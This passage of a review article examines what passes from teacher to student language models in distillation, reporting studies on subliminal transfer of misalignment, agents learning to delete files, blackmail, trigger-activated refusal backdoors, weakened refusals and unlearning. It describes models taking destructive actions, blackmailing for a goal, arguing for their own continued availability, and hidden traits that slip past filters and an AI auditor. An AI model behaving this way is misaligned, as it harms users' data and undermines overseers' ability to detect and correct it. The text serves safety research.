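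The next table shows what share of responses from students based on Llama 3.1 8B were coherent but misaligned. The original model's rate was 6.7 per cent and the teachers' average was 83.3 per cent.

| Training method | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-text distillation | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Logit distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

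Askin and colleagues found that a teacher's scores on harmless text were enough to pass misalignment to a student through on-policy distillation. They removed the student's occasional harmful responses before each update, and misalignment still reached the same level. Distillation was therefore not just reinforcing harmful responses that the student already wrote.

One test on Qwen3-14B separated the effect of the teacher's probabilities from the effect of who wrote the text. A teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied probabilities for responses written by another model, which was misaligned only on summaries about sport. The student's average misalignment was 51.7 per cent, almost the same as the 52.8 per cent it reached when the medical teacher wrote the responses itself. When the two models exchanged roles, the average was 12.8 per cent. The teacher's probabilities mattered much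 more than who wrote the text, although the low rates on mathematics show that the choice of prompts can limit what passes to the student.

The misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. The student distilled from the medical tutor gave misaligned responses to 45.2 per cent of requests for finance tutoring and 25.8 per cent of requests for sport summaries. The misalignment was broader than an action pattern, but it still depended on the task.

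### Agents that learn to delete

In most of these tests, a model makes one decision. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) followed agents through several steps in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it plan harmless tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clean", and trained the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest.

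Dang and colleagues then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In the multi-step version, the student could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

| | Destructive first action, single step | Destructive first action, several steps | Something permanently destroyed, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
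| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The two control students show that part of the single-step effect came from distillation in general. The teachers' plans were short and went straight to one action, so their students learned to act at once. When the agents could investigate before acting, the controls' first actions were almost as safe as the original model's, but the deletion teacher's student remained much more destructive.

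The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 35.5 per cent is an average of three training runs that gave 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter student of the same teacher chose destructive actions 16.6 per cent of the time, up from 3.6 per cent before distillation. A Qwen student's rate rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent, but one of its three runs ended below the starting rate.

The student could not have learned this by copying visible choices. The plans that passed the filter used less consequential actions than those of the teacher trained on reversible actions, so a student that imitated them should have become more careful. An AI auditor found only one suspicious plan among 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the effect. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter may have leaked information, because it discarded 39 to 84 per cent of this teacher's plans and hardly any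 of the controls'. The subjects missing from the data could then indicate what the teacher tends to do. But the effect also appeared in larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter, so this is at most part of the explanation.

### Traces, personas and hidden signals

The simplest explanation for all these results is that filters miss mild forms of a behaviour, and the student generalises from these to stronger forms. This fits the distress experiment well, since most of the answers caught by the stricter filter were borderline cases, and fainter ones presumably remained. It would also explain why deletion failed, because the remaining answers still come from the same teacher. It is harder to apply to correct science answers, because it is unclear what a mild form of accepting harm to pedestrians would look like in them.

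Another explanation is that the student infers what kind of assistant would write the training data and then behaves like that assistant in general. This explanation draws on the persona selection model, which holds that a pretrained model can imitate many characters and that later training selects one of them. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) provides evidence that ordinary text can reveal such a character. Amram told a model to act helpfully while secretly wishing to harm the user, and filtered out answers to everyday dilemmas that showed signs of this wish. He then measured the probability a pretrained model assigned to each answer after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description.

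Given 30 answers at a time, this method separated the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly which assistant had written the answers. A pretrained model from another family did nearly as well as the original, so the signal did not depend on shared weights.

Small differences add up in this way during training too. If each answer is on average only 1.1 times as likely to come from a harmful assistant as from a harmless one, 30 answers together are about 17 times as likely to come from the harmful one, and a student trains on thousands. A reader who judges answers one at a time would not notice the difference. Amram also trained students on the secretly harmful model's answers and found the students no more harmful than controls. But that model hadn't behaved harmfully in his tests either, so there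 was little harmful behaviour to pass on.

Several results suggest that students acquired separate dispositions, each of which spreads to similar situations, rather than a whole persona. If they had adopted a whole persona, the teacher's traits should tend to pass together. But Google DeepMind found that Gemini's three behaviours responded differently to the same changes in the data, so no single "Gemini-ness" accounts for them. Gemma's student stayed negative after it stopped identifying as Gemma. Students of the harm-accepting teacher took more risks with other people's safety but did not reliably comply with more harmful requests. A student could still infer each disposition from faint traces.

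Hidden signals that depend on shared weights are a good explanation for the results of Askin and colleagues and for much of what Dang and colleagues found, because their main students started from the teacher's base model. In such pairs, a student can recover a direction in its own activations from text unrelated to the trait, as Blank and colleagues showed for animal preferences. These signals can't easily explain blackmail passing from Gemma to Nemotron, or caution passing from Qwen3 to Granite. Google DeepMind also considers this explanation unlikely for Gemini, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash base model started from different initial weights.

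### A test for a transmitted goal

None of these experiments shows that a student acquired its teacher's goal. In the blackmail replication, the prompt told the model to serve American interests and then put that aim in conflict with the company's plans. Nearly all the transfer appeared in this version of the test. Without the conflict, the student rarely blackmailed anyone, so it had learned to be more willing to use blackmail for a goal the prompt supplied. In ManagerBench, the prompt also supplies the objective, and the model chooses between two options.

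The deletion agent also behaved as if it had a disposition rather than a goal. It chose destruction when the task left the choice open, but students in nearly every setup complied at least 97 per cent of the time when the prompt forbade it. An agent pursuing destruction as a goal might have tried to get around the prohibition. It might also have obeyed because it expected to fail, but nothing in the results suggests this.

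The closest case is an experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy on self-preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote responses arguing that an AI's continued operation matters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on them. In one test, the student worked as a university help desk during an account migration. It recommended keeping itself available and cited its experience with users' problems, even after the user had repeatedly asked for only a short note. The situation was new, but the training responses had used the same kind of argument. The judge found no refusal or deception.

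A better test would begin with a teacher whose goal is known but whose demonstrations do not show which goal it has. Suppose the teacher's goal is to free disk space, and it always does so by deleting old logs. After distillation, researchers could test the student in situations where a habit, a disposition and the goal would lead to different actions.

| Situation | Habit of deleting logs | Preference for irreversible actions | Goal of freeing disk space |
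|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion is disabled but compression works | Tries to delete anyway | Looks for another irreversible action | Compresses the logs |
| The disk is almost empty | Deletes | Deletes | Leaves the logs alone |
| Each deletion creates a larger backup | Deletes | Deletes | Stops deleting |

The prompt must not mention disk space, and the training data must not describe compression as a way to save space. Researchers would also have to ask the student directly to free space, to confirm that it can. Otherwise a weak student's failure, like that of the small Llama model in the blackmail test, would not be evidence about its goals. A second student should learn from a teacher that deletes the same logs for another reason, such as protecting privacy. If both students behave alike, the demonstrations passed on at most what the two teachers had in common.

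*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a way to score such a test. It measures how well an agent does by each of two goals on "distinguishing levels", where the goals require different actions. An agent that does well by the wrong goal has misgeneralised, while one that does badly by both may be incompetent. Researchers could also examine the student's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on an agent's activations to read its planned next steps and its beliefs about where its goal was. If a student switched to compression and its activations already represented the space this would free, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal than another deleted file.

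## Behaviour the teacher seldom shows

Some of a teacher's behaviour appears only under a condition that ordinary prompts rarely meet. If one prompt in a million meets the condition, a training set of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one example. A developer would need about 3 million prompts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Without an example, sampled text gives the student nothing that links the condition to the behaviour.

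Behaviour can also be rare because the teacher gives it a low probability. If a teacher begins a refusal one time in a thousand, a thousand sampled answers will contain about one refusal, which could easily be too few for the student to learn from. Logit distillation instead trains the student to match the 0.001 probability after every prompt. This wouldn't help with behaviour that appears only under a rare condition if the teacher's probabilities were ordinary until that condition arose, but training a model to behave differently under one condition may also change its probabilities elsewhere.

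### Backdoors and benchmark answers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. They compared this backdoor with a second hidden property, extra training on a benchmark. Each teacher taught a student of its own size and a smaller one, using either 3,000 number lists or 3,000 answers to everyday questions. The students trained on the sampled text or on the teacher's probabilities for it, and saw no examples of the backdoor.

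The teachers refused at least 98.5 per cent of prompts with a trigger. The table gives averages for the four students. ARC-Challenge, like GPQA, is a multiple-choice science test.

| Student trained on | Refusals, most effective trigger | Refusals, average of four triggers | Change on GPQA (points) | Change on ARC-Challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled number lists | 1.1% | 2.1% | +3.2 | +2.4 |
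| Probabilities for number lists | 5.0% | 9.9% | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Sampled answers | 1.1% | 1.3% | +4.8 | +3.2 |
| Probabilities for answers | 57.5% | 31.0% | +4.8 | +2.5 |

Students trained on text sampled from the teacher refused no more often than the original models did. When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for everyday answers, refusal rates under the most effective trigger ranged from 19 per cent in the smallest Qwen student to 85.5 per cent in the larger Gemma student.

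The backdoor also affected the teachers' behaviour on prompts without a trigger, which may help explain this result. The teachers refused 2 to 5.5 per cent of these prompts. On the same kind of prompt, the Qwen teacher gave each token of its standard refusal sentence an average probability of about 0.76, given the tokens before it. The original model gave about 0.007 even with a trigger present. At 0.76 per token, the chance of generating the whole sentence of about 20 tokens is roughly 0.4 per cent, so it would rarely appear in sampled text, even though the teacher's token probabilities reflect the tendency to refuse.

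The students trained on probabilities for answers also learned something about when to refuse. Leakage alone would have made them more likely to refuse any prompt, but with the most effective trigger, they refused only 4 to 6 per cent of prompts that did not contain it. The triggers make a prompt read oddly, though the original models still answered such prompts. Testing the students on equally odd prompts without a trigger would show whether they had learned the trigger itself or a general readiness to refuse confusing requests.

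The benchmark results seem to show the opposite, because scores rose even after training on sampled numbers. Mansurov and colleagues explain that benchmark training changes a teacher's probabilities on many inputs, while a backdoor leaves them mostly unchanged until the trigger appears. As a control, they repeated the distillation with a Qwen teacher that had no benchmark training. The next table shows results for the smallest student, which initially answered 52 of 198 GPQA questions correctly and scored 50.0 per cent on ARC-Challenge.

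| Student trained on | GPQA, ordinary teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, ordinary teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled number lists | 56 right | 59 right | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Probabilities for number lists | 56 right | 58 right | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Sampled answers | 52 right | 62 right | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Probabilities for answers | 51 right | 59 right | 49.0% | 56.7% |

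With sampled number lists, the benchmark teacher's advantage on GPQA was 1.5 percentage points, or three of the 198 questions. Guessing among four options would get about 50 right, and every student in this table scored near that level. Each result also comes from a single run. The GPQA evidence for transfer through numbers is therefore very weak, even though the teacher had trained on all the test questions.

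The ARC-Challenge evidence is stronger. That test has 1,172 questions, so the 8.9-point advantage with sampled numbers is about 104 questions. The teacher had trained only on separate practice questions, so the student gained a skill rather than leaked answers. The skill may have been narrow, since the teacher's benchmark training consisted of answering with a single letter. Gemma students also gained very little. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma already scored too high to improve much, but the smaller Gemma student scored 77.8 per cent and its teacher 88.6, so the student had plenty of room to improve.

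### Abilities the teacher no longer shows

Developers sometimes train a model to stop using a dangerous ability, which researchers call unlearning. The ability disappears from its outputs, but much of it can remain in the weights, and a little further training brings it back. A developer who uses such a model as a teacher wants the student not to learn the ability that remains in the teacher's weights.

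In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training a model to produce perfect outputs is enough to remove an ability. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages until the two nearly agreed. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to match the oracle in the same way.

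When Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the others. The model that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The three had behaved almost identically before this training, so the difference inside the models had not been visible in their outputs.

No oracle exists in practice, so Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a student with random weights. They did the same with a model that could do arithmetic, removing multiplication and division but keeping addition and subtraction. The students kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers. Success varied with the teacher, and one unlearning method left a teacher with only 62 per cent accuracy on the arithmetic it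 was meant to keep, compared with 80 per cent for a better method. That teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. To save computation, Lee and colleagues proposed starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to erase. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ makes the ability harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data needed labels.

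The method worked less well on a realistic test, which was to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B. The model became harder to retrain, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as was used in its original pretraining.

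They used full probabilities, the same channel that passed on Mansurov's backdoors. The outcome probably differed because one of their unlearning methods trains the teacher to give every token a similar probability on the unwanted subject, which leaves little for a student to learn. The random starting weights also matter, because a student that began as a pruned copy of its teacher, or that had been pretrained on text about the subject, could still have the ability.

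### Refusals

A model's refusals of harmful requests are conditional too, and a typical training set of harmless prompts contains few of them. If the student already refuses harmful requests, distillation can also weaken that behaviour. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this with teachers and students that had all had safety training. The students trained on 15,000 harmless instructions, with equal weight on the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities.

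For each student, the table shows how often it complied with harmful requests on the test where distillation in chat format did the most damage. Chat format adds the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

| Student and test | Before | Reference answers only, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
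| Gemma, 2 billion, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

The teachers' safety training did not protect the students. For Gemma and Qwen, training on the reference answers alone did about as much damage as training with a teacher, so the cause was probably fine-tuning in general. Only the Llama student did clearly worse with a teacher.

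Llama's compliance on HarmBench reached 29.8 per cent when both teacher and student used plain text, but stayed between 11 and 14 per cent when either one alone used chat format. The combination of formats therefore mattered more than the student's format alone, although Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's chat format.

Distillation need not weaken refusals when the teacher is a copy of the student. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on answers to harmless prompts, with a copy of each model as its teacher. When the teachers were unaltered, the Llama 2 student complied with only 2 per cent of harmful requests and the Qwen2.5 student with 6 per cent, hardly more than before training. The researchers then suppressed the teachers' refusals with a steering vector.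 The most strongly steered Llama 2 teacher complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests and its student with 33 per cent. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 92 and 60 per cent. A student can therefore learn weaker refusals from a teacher's answers to harmless prompts, at least when both share a base model.

Showing the student many refusals doesn't always make it safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, designed to elicit harmful answers. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1 per cent of the time. After training, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent. Llama's rate rose slightly, but within the variation between runs.

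About a third of o1-mini's responses were careful answers near the edge of what is safe, rather than plain refusals. When the researchers removed these answers from the training data, the harm shrank or reversed. The students may have learned to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where their teacher stopped. General forgetting probably contributed, since all three students also got worse at school mathematics.

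Refusals can still pass to a student when a developer trains for them directly. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a steering vector to make a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used on-policy distillation to train students from that teacher. The paper reports that the students acquired the teacher's safety features but did not start refusing harmless requests.

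### Toxicity, stereotyping and privacy

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of safety behaviour in four of DeepSeek-R1's students. It compares each student with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. The toxicity test asked models to continue offensive text, and the stereotyping test asked whether they agreed with prejudiced statements. In the privacy test, the prompt contained people's personal details and three examples of an assistant disclosing them. Each cell gives the comparison model's result, then the student's.

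| Student | Toxicity score | Stereotyped answers | Personal details disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 11.9 → 23.3 | 16% → 39% | 96% → 40% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32.6 → 15.7 | 2% → 2% | 96% → 49% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 → 19.7 | 0% → 1% | 97% → 40% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 27.4 → 22.4 | 0% → 0% | 97% → 71% |
| Average | 20.0 → 20.3 | 4.5% → 10.5% | 97% → 50% |

Average toxicity stayed flat because large increases and decreases offset each other. Nearly all of the rise in stereotyping came from the smallest student. The other three students also gave stereotyped answers slightly more often when the prompt told them to ignore content policies without naming a group to target, but their rates stayed at 4 per cent or lower.

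Disclosures fell in every row of the table, by an average of 47 percentage points. The students explicitly refused only about 15 per cent of these requests on average, so refusals were not the main reason. Often a student gave neither the requested detail nor a refusal, which could reflect confusion as much as discretion. When the three examples showed an assistant refusing, average disclosure fell from 28 to 5 per cent, but the 7-billion-parameter student disclosed slightly more than its comparison model.

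Kini and colleagues also report that distilled models scored 20 per cent on a test of refusing harmful requests, compared with 80 per cent for instruction-tuned models. They interpret such differences as safety behaviour lost in training. But the four distilled models began as pretrained models without the comparison models' safety training, so they had no such behaviour to lose. The result better supports the conclusion that learning to reason from R1's text did not teach them to refuse reliably. The study didn't test R1 itself, so it can't show how much of any property passed from teacher to student.

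### Claims about unauthorised distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and later, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" those safeguards.

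The cautious version of the claim has good support. Anthropic says the companies mainly sought coding, tool use and reasoning. Prompts on those subjects would produce few refusals for a student to learn from. The companies also had only Claude's text, and Mansurov's refusal backdoor did not pass to the student through text. Safeguards that operate outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests, can't pass to a student.

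The stronger version is a claim about the finished models, but Anthropic gives no test results for them. Their safety also depends on what their developers did before and after distillation. A company can train its own model to refuse, or collect the refusals it wants. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write answers that avoided politically sensitive subjects, probably to train its models to do the same. Some cautious behaviour may also pass unintentionally, as harm avoidance did through Tang and Yen's science answers.

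Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, so independent tests would be valuable. The most informative test would give the same harmful requests to Claude, to the student before and after distillation, and to a copy of the original student trained on similar text from another source. If the distilled model refused less often than both the original student and the copy, Claude's text would be the likely cause. If it refused as rarely as it had before distillation, Claude's safeguards had not passed to it. A developer could fix that with its own safety training, but a model released without such training would be as dangerous as Anthropic warns, provided it had acquired Claude's dangerous abilities.
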